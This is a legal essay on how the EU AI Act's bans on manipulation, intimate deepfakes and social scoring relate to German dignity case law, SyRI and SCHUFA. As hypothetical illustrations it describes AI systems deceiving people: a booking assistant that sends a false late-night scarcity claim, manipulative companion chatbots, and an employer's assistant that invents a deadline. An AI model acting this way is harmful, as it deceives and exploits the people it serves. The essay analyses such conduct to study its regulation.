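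In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice stopped treating polygraph tests as a violation of dignity when the suspect volunteers. It no longer believed that a polygraph looked into a person's soul, since the machine only measures physical reactions. The judges still excluded the results because they considered the test wholly unsuitable as evidence. In the common "control question" version, the examiner compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime and questions about other misconduct. The theory is that guilty people react more strongly to the first kind and innocent people to the second. After hearing experts, the judges found no scientific basis for this theory.

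Suspects still couldn't use a polygraph to clear themselves, but the reason for the ban had changed, and so had the sort of argument that could overturn it. Under the 1954 reasoning, a more accurate lie detector would have been worse because it would reveal more of the suspect's mind. Since 1998 the ban has depended on research into how well polygraphs work, and a sufficiently accurate one would be admissible for suspects who volunteer.

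The 1998 judgment did not change the rules on hypnosis and deception, and there is a good reason to treat them differently from polygraph tests. People who take a polygraph test know what is happening and can stop at any time. Hypnosis and deception impair the judgement people need to notice that something has gone too far and withdraw their consent. Someone who agrees to them in advance has to trust the other side to stay within the agreement, which is risky when the other side is a police officer who wants a confession.

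Consent to such methods can still be worth something. A smoker can sensibly hire a hypnotist, because she sets the aim herself and can check afterwards whether she still smokes. Poker players also agree to let each other bluff. The hotel chain is more like the police officer. It wanted to fill a room, an aim the guest didn't share, and she had no way to discover that it had deceived her, so even a much clearer consent box would have given her little protection.

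### Assisted suicide

In 2015 the German parliament made it a crime to regularly offer help with suicide, whether or not for profit. It worried that such services would come to seem normal and that old or ill people would feel pressure to use them. Seriously ill people, doctors and assisted-suicide associations challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck it down in February 2020.

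The judges held that the right to develop one's personality, which they derive partly from human dignity, includes a right to end one's own life and to accept help that others offer. A person need not be terminally ill to have this right, and the state may not assess whether their reasons are good enough. People who freely decide to die act as subjects, pursuing their own aims. In a clear statement of the case for empowerment, the judges concluded that dignity is the basis of self-determination and does not limit it.

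The judges did not accept every request as a free decision. A decision is free only if no acute mental disorder distorts the person's judgement, they know the relevant facts and alternatives, nobody has subjected them to undue influence or pressure, and the decision is reasonably firm and lasting. Parliament may check that these conditions are met, for instance by requiring counselling or a waiting period, and may act against real risks to people's autonomy. But it may not make it practically impossible to find help, or use criminal law merely to preserve a moral consensus. Hassemer's dissent in the incest case makes a similar point about criminal law.

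The 2020 judgment didn't overrule the peep show or laser game decisions, which came from a different court and concerned licences and police orders. But it makes their reasoning about consent difficult to defend, because if a woman can exercise her dignity by choosing assisted suicide, it would be strange for her to lose it by choosing to perform in a peep show.

A defender of the older cases could reply that dying is among the most personal decisions anyone makes, while a peep show is commercial entertainment. This reply has some force, since the judges stressed how closely a decision about death is tied to a person's identity. But the distinction requires officials to judge which choices are serious enough to deserve respect, and the 2020 judgment forbids them from doing so when the choice is as serious as ending one's life. Wackenheim's job may have looked trivial to a judge even though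 it was his livelihood.

The more convincing way to preserve some of the older results is to appeal to other people's interests, or to doubts about whether the consent was free. Both arguments let people decide what their own dignity requires. They also depend on facts about the situation, which the court in the peep-show case did not think it needed.

### Consent to AI-made intimate images

Lack of consent is an element of the AI Act's new ban on intimate images. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity. It applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or alteration. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, large companies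 that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Because the ban in point (ba) has no harm threshold, an advertising agency breaks it by making a realistic nude video of a singer for a pitch without her consent, even if it deletes the video and she never finds out. If she had consented, the agency would not have broken the ban, even if she later regretted it and suffered badly.

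Besides citing dignity and psychological harm, the European Union says in recital 11 that such material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse against individuals". In recital 14, it defends the ban by pointing out that the ban does not cover "generation or manipulation with the person's consent".

The consent element fits dignity as empowerment, since it lets people decide how others may depict their bodies. It also fits the harm view, on which consent removes the wrong. It fits badly with the reasoning in the 1981 peep-show case. A company that sells realistic sexual videos of a consenting actress offers her to unseen customers at least as impersonally as any peep show did, yet point (ba) does not prohibit this. The consent element therefore can't show whether the legislature cared more about dignity or harm, but it counts against reading "dignity" in recital 11 as a value that people may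 not waive.

The standard of consent is strict. An actress who agrees to one AI-generated nude scene has not agreed to a second, and someone who posts a swimsuit photo has not agreed to have software remove the swimsuit. A company that sells a system intended for making such images must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Having the uploader tick a box for that person would presumably not be enough.

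Consent does not decide everything, though. In exceptional cases, doctors may generate intimate depictions of an unconscious patient for diagnosis or treatment. The ban also leaves out some things that people would never agree to. The European Union's examples of permitted edits include replacing the background, so someone could take a nude photo that a woman posed for on a beach and replace the beach with her office without breaking this rule. She might well feel degraded, but point (ba) would not help her, although other laws on privacy or a person's image may.

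The ban also limits what providers must answer for. A provider breaks it if making the prohibited images is the system's intended purpose. Otherwise, three further conditions must all hold:

- The system's design or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
- Users can get that result without significant technical modification.
- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

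Safeguards could include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the risk or sufficiently reduce it. A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so generating a nude image by accident is not an offence.

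These conditions treat the same image differently depending on how it came about. Suppose an image generator refuses 9,990 of 10,000 requests for forbidden images and lets ten through. Ten people have had their bodies depicted without permission, and the provider may still have complied. A strict dignity theorist can accept this, just as they can accept a chatbot's occasional errors, because nobody designed the system to do it. But the duty to install safeguards involves weighing costs against likely misuse, which is ordinary harm prevention.

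A separate ban, point (bb), covers child sexual abuse material and makes no exception for consent, mainly because children cannot give valid consent to this. But the ban also covers wholly synthetic material, which may depict no actual child. For that material, the European Union relies on the risk that it will normalise and perpetuate sexual violence against children. Like the argument against the laser game, this one concerns what the material does to those who use it. However, the feared harm is far graver and falls on children who have no say, so a harm theorist can support a ban with much less certainty that the harm will occur.

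Neither view explains the bans' geographic reach, since a woman outside Europe has the same dignity as one inside it and a fake nude video can injure her just as badly. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and eight other organisations point out that companies can still export systems that are banned inside the European Union. They also object that the Union rushed the two bans through and ignored the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5.

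Unlike point (ba), the ban on manipulation has no consent clause. Adding one for deception would make little sense, because a guest who gave specific and informed permission to receive a false message would know that it was false.

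## What the ban on manipulation covers and what it leaves lawful

The ban on manipulation has no consent clause, so Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act uses other conditions to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. The ban applies only if an AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An authority must also show a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a separate condition.

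### Technique and distortion

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The European Commission's examples include images shown too briefly to notice and spoken messages hidden under other sounds. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, for instance by playing background audio that makes people anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone.

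The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. *Recital 29*, which the European Commission has published online, includes such techniques in the Act's reasons for this ban and the related ban on exploiting vulnerable people.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission points out that a system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers reward manipulation. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions, and it is similarly lenient about a chatbot's ordinary factual errors.

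A dignity theorist who tolerates a chatbot's unintentional errors would draw a similar but not identical line. A company can break the ban through carelessness alone, although it is hard to say that a careless company used anyone as a means.

Material distortion requires more than a minor influence on a decision. The European Commission borrows the test from consumer law, under which authorities ask how an average member of the targeted group would react. If a system tailors its messages to individuals, authorities may instead ask how it affects a particular person. This matters in the hotel case because the average traveller might go on comparing offers at eleven at night, whereas the assistant had information indicating that this customer would not. Authorities can also act before anyone has made a bad decision, if the circumstances and the available science indicate that the system is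 likely to cause one.

### Significant harm

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider several factors:

- how severe the harm is
- its context, and whether it adds to other harm
- how many people it affects, and how intensely
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it

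The Commission takes these factors by analogy from other EU laws. The two judgments it cites, one of them on cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, concern protected natural sites. Serious injuries, destroyed property and encouragement to self-harm will meet the threshold, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually will not.

Psychological harm is harder to judge because, as the Commission concedes, it can build up unnoticed and is difficult to measure. Its examples include two kinds of AI companion. One imitates human emotion to be more appealing, which leads users to spend more time with it. This is lawful if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The ban may apply to the other, which uses emotional cues to make people so dependent that their behaviour resembles addiction and could end in suicide or violence. The two apps could share most of their code and differ mainly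 in their effects on users, which a developer can only estimate before release.

The causal link depends partly on what the provider could have foreseen. The European Commission describes a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without resting or drinking water. If the provider could have expected some users to follow this advice and have heart attacks, and it took no suitable precautions, it breaks the ban even if it meant well. The provider isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their life that it could not have known about.

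### How the threshold changed after 2021

In the Commission's first draft of the Act, published in 2021, the ban covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour that caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended distortion, harm to groups and financial harm, additions that the Future of Privacy Forum attributes to amendments by the European Parliament. Unlike the draft, the final text requires the harm to be significant.

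These changes widened the ban in some ways and narrowed it in others. A chatbot that empties a pensioner's bank account by posing as his grandson would probably have escaped the 2021 draft, because it uses no subliminal technique and the main loss is financial. The final ban covers it. A game that used inaudible sounds to keep people playing and left them mildly anxious might have broken the draft rule, but it probably doesn't meet the final threshold.

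The history supports the view that the threshold is meant to keep the ban proportionate. Once the text mentioned manipulative techniques in general, it needed some limit to avoid threatening a lot of ordinary marketing. But the draft already required some kind of harm, so the Commission never proposed to ban manipulation as such.

### Small losses for many people

Much commercial manipulation costs each person very little. If an AI shopping assistant with one million users misleads 4 per cent of them, and each loses €50, then 40,000 people lose a total of €2 million.

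It isn't clear whether this counts as significant harm. The European Commission says that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case", which seems to rule out adding up losses of €50. Yet it also treats the number of people affected as relevant, and Article 5(1)(a) expressly mentions harm to a "group of persons". The likeliest way to reconcile these statements is that large numbers add weight only to harm that is already serious, in which case the losses of most of the 40,000 don't count.

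An authority could still argue that the loss was significant for some of those misled, for example if 1 per cent of them, or 400 people, had set the money aside for electricity or medicine. The assistant might also mislead the same customers every month, costing each of them €600 a year. Recital 29 mentions harms that accumulate over time.

A harm theorist is willing to add up small losses and so should find the narrow reading odd, since the total is €2 million whether 40,000 people lose €50 or 40 people lose €50,000. A dignity theorist would object that if the company sent the misleading message to all its users, it also wronged the 960,000 who lost nothing. So neither justification explains why the ban should ignore the shopping assistant, unless some other law deals with it.

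### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique or appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A truthful advertisement can therefore break this ban. One of the European Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans, which they may accept out of desperation.

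The list of vulnerabilities is closed. Refugees, people in heavy debt and people temporarily out of work may qualify, but lonely people don't, because the Commission considers that loneliness can affect anyone and isn't specific to a social or economic situation. The hotel guest's late-evening tiredness wouldn't qualify either. An authority would have to use Article 5(1)(a) against an app that exploits adults' loneliness.

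Whether a harm is significant also depends on how vulnerable the people affected are. The European Commission says that a risk acceptable for adults will often be unacceptable for children, and it recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain. Its example is a toy that rewards a child with virtual praise for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. The dignity and harm justifications support the same conclusion here, since children are easier to exploit and hurt than adults.

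### Persuasion and the Commission's examples

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to decide for themselves, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. According to the Commission, it also often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. A practice that complies with data protection and other laws is more likely to count as persuasion.

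This account mixes how a system influences people with how they fare afterwards, although the first does not determine the second. A swindler may happen to sell a good investment, and an honest dealer may sell a car that the buyer later regrets. The Commission's example of manipulation is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the prices were normal, as in the hotel case, the system would be just as covert, but its customers would lose no money.

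The Commission also discusses a language app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. It says the app isn't manipulative if it works transparently and users freely choose it after being told what it does. Consent can therefore matter under Article 5(1)(a), even though the article doesn't mention it. The Commission doesn't quite explain how, since the article lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones, and a technique is still subliminal if the learner agreed to it. A better explanation is that the app hasn't distorted anyone's decision, because its users knew what they were choosing.

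In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The European Commission considers this lawful because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It doesn't say that the users agreed to the techniques. A chatbot that used them to steer people towards cigarettes would very likely break the ban, though it would bypass their judgement in the same way.

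The reasoning about the smokers is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the ban protects people from becoming "mere tools". The chatbot arguably doesn't treat people as tools if they came to it to stop smoking, because it serves their own aim. But suppose that a woman who enjoys smoking consults it about insomnia, and it subliminally turns her against cigarettes. Under the Commission's reasoning, the ban would still not cover this, even though the chatbot has replaced her aim with its own.

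In a simulated phishing attack, an employer sends staff fake scam messages to teach them to recognise real ones. The Commission considers this lawful because the deception is temporary, useful and harmless. A dignity theorist could agree if the staff knew that such tests would happen at some point, but otherwise the exercise would be hard to defend on a strict dignity view.

### Benetton and the limits of dignity

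A ban based on dignity alone would presumably have no harm threshold, so it could cover the hotel chain and the chatbot that turned the insomniac against cigarettes. How much further it would reach depends on what courts think dignity requires. Germany's Constitutional Court interpreted dignity narrowly in two judgments about advertising.

The German magazine *Stern* published three advertisements for the clothing company Benetton, showing a duck covered in oil, children at hard labour, and naked buttocks stamped with the words "H.I.V. POSITIVE". None promoted a particular product. An association that combats unfair competition sued the publisher, and in 1995 the Federal Court of Justice prohibited it from running the advertisements again. The court objected that Benetton was exploiting pity to improve its image. It also held that the HIV advertisement violated human dignity by presenting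 people with AIDS as branded and excluded from society.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgement of the First Senate of 12 December 2000* (2000) upheld the publisher's challenge to both rulings. The judges accepted that many people would disapprove of using suffering in this way, but they found no interest strong enough to justify restricting freedom of the press. They did not think an appeal to pity was any more intrusive than the common advertisements that arouse sexual desire or promise freedom and social success. They also held that the state may not restrict basic rights merely to spare people the sight of the world's misery.

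A violation of dignity would have justified the ban. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed that the law may ban advertisements that exclude, disparage or ridicule people, even when they address political questions. But it thought the photograph could at least as easily be read as a protest against the exclusion of people with HIV, and remarked that the same image could have advertised a congress on AIDS. A court had to consider that interpretation before finding a violation of dignity.

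The Federal Court of Justice reconsidered the HIV advertisement in 2001 and prohibited it again. According to Palzer (2003), in *Constitutional Court Overturns Shock Advertising Ruling Again*, the court now argued that Benetton had portrayed people with AIDS as objects for making a profit, and that a call for solidarity was cynical if its purpose was to sell something unrelated. This argument closely resembles the object formula.

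In March 2003 the Constitutional Court overturned this ruling as well. It reasoned that the basic rights give effect to human dignity, so a court needs a specific reason to find that someone has violated dignity by exercising one of them. The advertiser's wish to profit from the attention was not a sufficient reason. As Smith explains in *More Disagreement Over Human Dignity*, an advertiser's purpose can help a court interpret an advertisement, but it can't by itself make a respectful message degrading. Smith thinks the key to the decision may be the judges' remark that banning advertising that addresses suffering would ignore reality, because so much of today's advertising influences people's values and opinions.

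If a profit motive doesn't violate the dignity of the people an advertisement depicts, it is unlikely to violate the dignity of those who see it. A clothing company could use AI to write moving advertisements about refugees without violating dignity in the Court's sense, as long as it didn't demean the refugees. Basing the ban on dignity would therefore not make emotional advertising unlawful in general.

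The hotel case is different because Benetton didn't lie to anyone or wait until a particular reader was weakest, and its photographs had special protection for raising social issues. A false message about how fast hotel rooms are selling doesn't contribute to public debate. A dignity-based ban could cover it without contradicting either judgment, though a German court might still find an ordinary commercial lie too minor to violate dignity.

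### EU rules without a harm threshold

Other EU laws already prohibit much of the manipulation that Article 5(1)(a) leaves out. For the hotel guest, the most important is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. According to the European Commission, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a purchase. It doesn't have to prove that anybody changed their mind, or what percentage of people would, and the directive doesn't require significant harm. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, though the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may impair such a person's judgement.

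The hotel chain would probably break this law, since a false claim about demand is likely to make people book. The shopping assistant that cost 40,000 people €50 each would probably break it too. A defender of the harm threshold can therefore say that this law protects these customers even though Article 5 does not.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, bans manipulative design, again without requiring significant harm. But the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. The chain's own booking assistant would fall outside the ban for both reasons.

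The EU's ban on subliminal advertising in audiovisual media comes closest to a rule about process alone. If a television channel flashes a chewing gum logo too briefly for viewers to notice, it breaks the rule even if nobody buys the gum. An AI chatbot that did the same wouldn't break Article 5(1)(a), because buying gum isn't significant harm.

In November 2026, the European Commission announced a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, which would include the hotel chain. A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to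 it without a new law.

The proposal would also replace the 2005 directive and cover unfair practices offline, so Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call its title a misnomer. They welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable, but they leave open whether it would protect people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

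The proposed rule on personalised prices does depend on harm. Under Article 13, a trader could not use profiling to set prices in a way "reasonably likely to cause harm" if it knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the rule as narrower than the headlines suggest. The proposal also omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, although the Commission's impact assessment had favoured one.

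*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports the proposal because it would set clearer limits. The proposal isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the new rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

### Whether the threshold is justified

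Critics of the threshold can point out that it exempts companies that use people as tools when this does little harm or has good results, which fits badly with the stated purpose of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum says the conditions for both bans are hard to meet and include highly subjective elements, such as whether a technique influenced the way someone formed an opinion. It also notes that profiling people for political advertising could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

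The European Commission reads Article 5 narrowly partly because the fines are high. That argument is weaker now that the Commission has proposed fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some widespread breaches of consumer law, including rules with no harm threshold. If 6 per cent is proportionate for a misleading interface that does little damage, the 7 per cent maximum under Article 5 can't explain why that article requires significant harm.

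A better defence of the threshold is that Article 5 bans supplying certain systems as well as using them. A hotel chain that breaks consumer law can delete the false message and keep its booking assistant, but a developer that breaks Article 5 may not put its system on the market in that form at all, even for customers who would have used it harmlessly. Without the threshold, the legislature would also need separate exceptions for phishing exercises and perhaps for some kinds of therapy.

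The other main defence is that consumer law deals with the less serious cases. That is true for the hotel guest, but consumer law protects people only when they deal with traders, while Article 5 protects them in every setting. Suppose an employer's AI assistant invents a deadline to make staff accept a new shift pattern. Consumer law doesn't apply because the employer isn't selling them anything, and Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply unless the new shifts do significant harm. Employment law may help in some countries, but the staff have less protection from this lie than from the same lie about a hotel room.

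The legislature could narrow this gap by removing the harm threshold where a company deliberately uses AI to deceive people and keeping it for other kinds of manipulation. Supporters of the dignity view would have reason to welcome this. Harm theorists could accept it too, if they had evidence that such deception usually causes harm and if the rule made an exception for uses like phishing exercises. Advertisers would remain free to appeal to people's emotions, as Benetton did.

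## What the ban on social scoring covers

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the ban on social scoring, has no harm threshold, so it can apply even if nobody loses anything. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, when the resulting score leads to worse treatment. The ban applies only if that treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from (the context test), is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour (the proportionality test), or both. It binds companies as well as public bodies, whereas Texas bans social scoring only by government.

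### What counts as a score

The European Commission reads most of these terms broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. The ban covers characteristics that a system infers or predicts as well as those it has on record.

The words "over a certain period of time" suggest that a single rating based on one situation isn't enough for the ban to apply. The European Commission gives the example of a refugee camp where an AI system analyses data from cameras and motion sensors over time to estimate which migrants might abscond. Passengers' ratings of a driver normally fall outside the ban, because they only combine individual opinions.

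The score must cause the worse treatment, but it needn't be the only cause. If an official combines an AI score with her own assessment, the ban can still apply if the score was important enough to the decision. A developer can also break the ban by selling a system intended to produce such treatment, or capable of producing it, even if no one has suffered yet.

### Worse treatment without damage

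Article 5(1)(c) refers to "detrimental or unfavourable treatment", and the European Commission distinguishes the two in paragraph 165 of its guidelines. Detrimental treatment involves some harm, while unfavourable treatment means only that a person fares worse than others, "without necessarily requiring a particular harm or damage". The Commission's example is singling people out for extra fraud inspections because of their score. Rewards can also count as unfavourable treatment, since giving some people priority for housing leaves others further down the list.

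The ban on social scoring is closer to a pure dignity rule than the ban on manipulation, which requires significant harm. Someone whose score leads to an inspection may lose only an afternoon if her papers are in order. But the authority has still ranked her below her neighbours, and dignity is about equal standing. The European Commission also expects the provider and the deployer to show that their scoring is legitimate, that they used only relevant data and that any worse treatment was justified.

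The ban, read literally, might even cover the hotel chain. The chain's assistant classified the customer over time as someone who gives in late at night, and used that classification to choose a lie to tell her. That treatment is unfavourable and hard to justify. The European Commission exempts targeted advertising only if it complies with consumer law, which the chain's message probably didn't. But the legislature set a harm threshold for manipulation, and using the scoring ban to get around that threshold would be a stretch.

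The proportionality test brings the ban closer to the harm view. The European Commission weighs how severely the treatment affects a person against how serious their behaviour was, taking into account the aim of the treatment. In one of its examples, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents who return library books late, put their rubbish out on the wrong day or don't volunteer enough. This punishment is disproportionate, but it might be acceptable if the residents had defrauded the benefits office. Dignity in the German sense can't be weighed this way, because no offence justifies violating it.

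The context test involves no such weighing. If a life insurer obtains a customer's spending data from her bank and raises her premium because of purchases unrelated to her eligibility, the ban applies even if the increase is small. Article 5(1)(c) therefore combines a fairly strict rule about where data may be used with a flexible rule about how badly the scorer may treat people.

### German decisions on personal data

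Germany's Federal Constitutional Court once faced a similar choice between strict and flexible rules. In the early 1960s, a woman in Bavaria refused to take part in an official survey that asked, among other things, where she had gone on holiday, how she had travelled and what sort of accommodation she had used. The district office fined her 100 marks. In the court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), the judges said that the state would violate human dignity if it forced people to let it register and catalogue their entire personality, even for anonymous statistics. But they upheld the holiday questions, which concerned people's conduct in the outside world and nothing intimate.

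A planned national census led to the next major decision, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983). The judges recognised a right to "informational self-determination", under which people may in principle decide who can know and use their personal data. They reasoned that people who can't tell what others know about them will try not to stand out. Someone who expects the authorities to record her presence at a demonstration might stay at home, which is bad for democracy as well as for her.

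The judges derived this right partly from human dignity, but they allowed the state to restrict it by a clear and proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest. They used dignity itself only to rule out the extreme case, in which the state compiles personality profiles of its citizens. The census answers could not produce such profiles unless someone linked them to other official records, so the judges allowed the census questions, subject to extra safeguards. They struck down several rules on passing the answers to other authorities, including one that let municipalities use them to correct their registers of residents. The context test in Article 5(1)(c) is based on a similar idea, that data people give for one purpose can hurt them when used for another.

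The third decision, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), concerned software that the state of Hesse bought from the American company Palantir in 2017. The software links police databases. The police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes. The court noted that such software can come close to producing a full profile of a person. The court considered it particularly intrusive for a machine to rate how dangerous someone is, and warned that self-learning systems can become too complex for anyone to check.

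But the judges decided the case by proportionality. They held that the law must either restrict such intrusive police methods to cases of at least an identifiable danger to particularly important interests, or narrowly limit the data and the methods. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg did neither for precautionary searches. The judges declared Hamburg's provision void and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its provision, with strict conditions in the meantime. Other states didn't have to give up such software. According to Euro Security (2023), Bavaria's interior minister responded by announcing a new legal basis for the system his police were planning.

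Under these decisions, dignity rules out a complete profile of a person, but for anything less, courts can weigh the person's right against the state's reasons. The state can therefore justify an almost complete profile if the danger is great enough. A dignity theorist may find this unsatisfying, because it is hard to say when a profile becomes complete. Article 5(1)(c) is more permissive in one respect. It doesn't prohibit complete profiles as such, only scoring that leads, or could lead, to certain kinds of worse treatment.

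### The welfare-fraud example

In one of the European Commission's examples, a welfare agency uses AI to estimate which recipients of household allowances are committing fraud. The system bases its estimates on the nationality or ethnic origin of a recipient's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, and how the recipient behaves on social platforms and performs at work. The Commission considers this prohibited because such data has no apparent connection with fraud. The Commission would still let the agency assess the risk of fraud from lawfully collected data that is relevant to the allowance.

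Suppose 200 of 10,000 recipients are cheating. If the agency inspects 1,000 recipients at random, it will catch about 20 cheats and bother 980 honest people. If it inspects the 1,000 with the highest scores and half the cheats are among them, it will catch 100 and bother 900. On a simple count of harm, using the score is better for both honest recipients and taxpayers.

A harm theorist should also ask who the 900 are. Random inspections fall on different people each year, whereas inspections based on the score might keep falling on the same families with a foreign spouse. Those families may become anxious or stop claiming money they need. These harms count, but someone has to measure them, and they might be smaller than the gains.

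A dignity theorist would object even if every inspection were short and polite, because the agency suspects an honest woman on the basis of whom she married. If the agency chose people at random, it might also inspect her without evidence, but everyone would have the same chance of being inspected. She also wouldn't have much to complain about if the agency came because her declared income didn't match her payslips, since that is a fact about her own claim. Article 5(1)(c) produces the result the dignity theorist wants, because an extra inspection is enough to count as unfavourable treatment.

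The two views agree about a harsher example. A tax authority profiles recipients of childcare benefit by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and labels some of them deliberate or grossly negligent fraudsters. It often stops their payments, demands back what they have received and denies them the usual arrangements for repaying debts. Many families fall into severe financial hardship. The European Commission points to a similar scandal in the Netherlands. A harm theorist could cite such cases to support a conclusive presumption against this kind of scoring, but would still need to know how often it causes this much harm.

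### SyRI

Dutch judges ruled on a system for detecting fraud before the AI Act existed. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, allowed the government to link data about people, including their work, taxes, fines, property and housing. It produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating. The authorities usually used it on particular neighbourhoods. They didn't notify the people named in the reports, although anyone could ask whether there was a report about them. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union confederation joined them.

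The Hague District Court ruled for the claimants in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). It weighed the public interest in preventing fraud against the right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention, and concluded that the legislation didn't strike a fair balance because SyRI's use was not transparent and verifiable enough. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular.

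Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the government did not appeal. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019. But because the judges used a balancing test, their ruling doesn't prohibit all fraud scoring. A more open system with better safeguards might have passed.

The Hague District Court also describes an earlier project that would be a difficult case for the context test. In 2005, authorities began checking the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures. If a man claims to live alone but uses enough water for four people, it is reasonable to ask him why. If an AI system now scored recipients this way, a literal reader of Article 5(1)(c) might say that the contexts are unrelated, because the water companies collected the data for billing. The European Commission would probably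 answer that the data is obviously connected to the recipient's claim.

### SCHUFA

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A woman known as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recounts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. The agency added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

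Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. The German judges who referred the case to the CJEU worried about a gap in this protection. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

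The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily, as Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Michalsons, the case then returned to the German judges to decide whether a national exemption permits such scoring. They had already expressed serious doubts about whether the German law on scoring was compatible with the GDPR.

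The European Commission has since relied on the judgment to interpret Article 5(1)(c). A public authority can't avoid the ban by buying its scores from a company, because a score may lead to unfavourable treatment even if another organisation produced it.

Article 22 fits the dignity view fairly well, since OQ could invoke it even if the lender was right to refuse her as a bad risk. But it isn't a pure dignity rule, because it requires a significant effect and allows contracts and legislation to override the right.

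### Whether useful scores are acceptable

Harm theorists can point out that people also suffer when nobody scores them. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow €1,000 and ten of them will repay nothing. A lender who can't tell them apart has to recover €10,000 from the other 90, or about €111 each. If a score leads the lender to refuse eight of the ten, along with five people who would have repaid, the lender has to recover only €2,000 from the 85 who repay, or about €24 each. The five people wrongly refused lose out, but the harm theorist would respond by improving the score.

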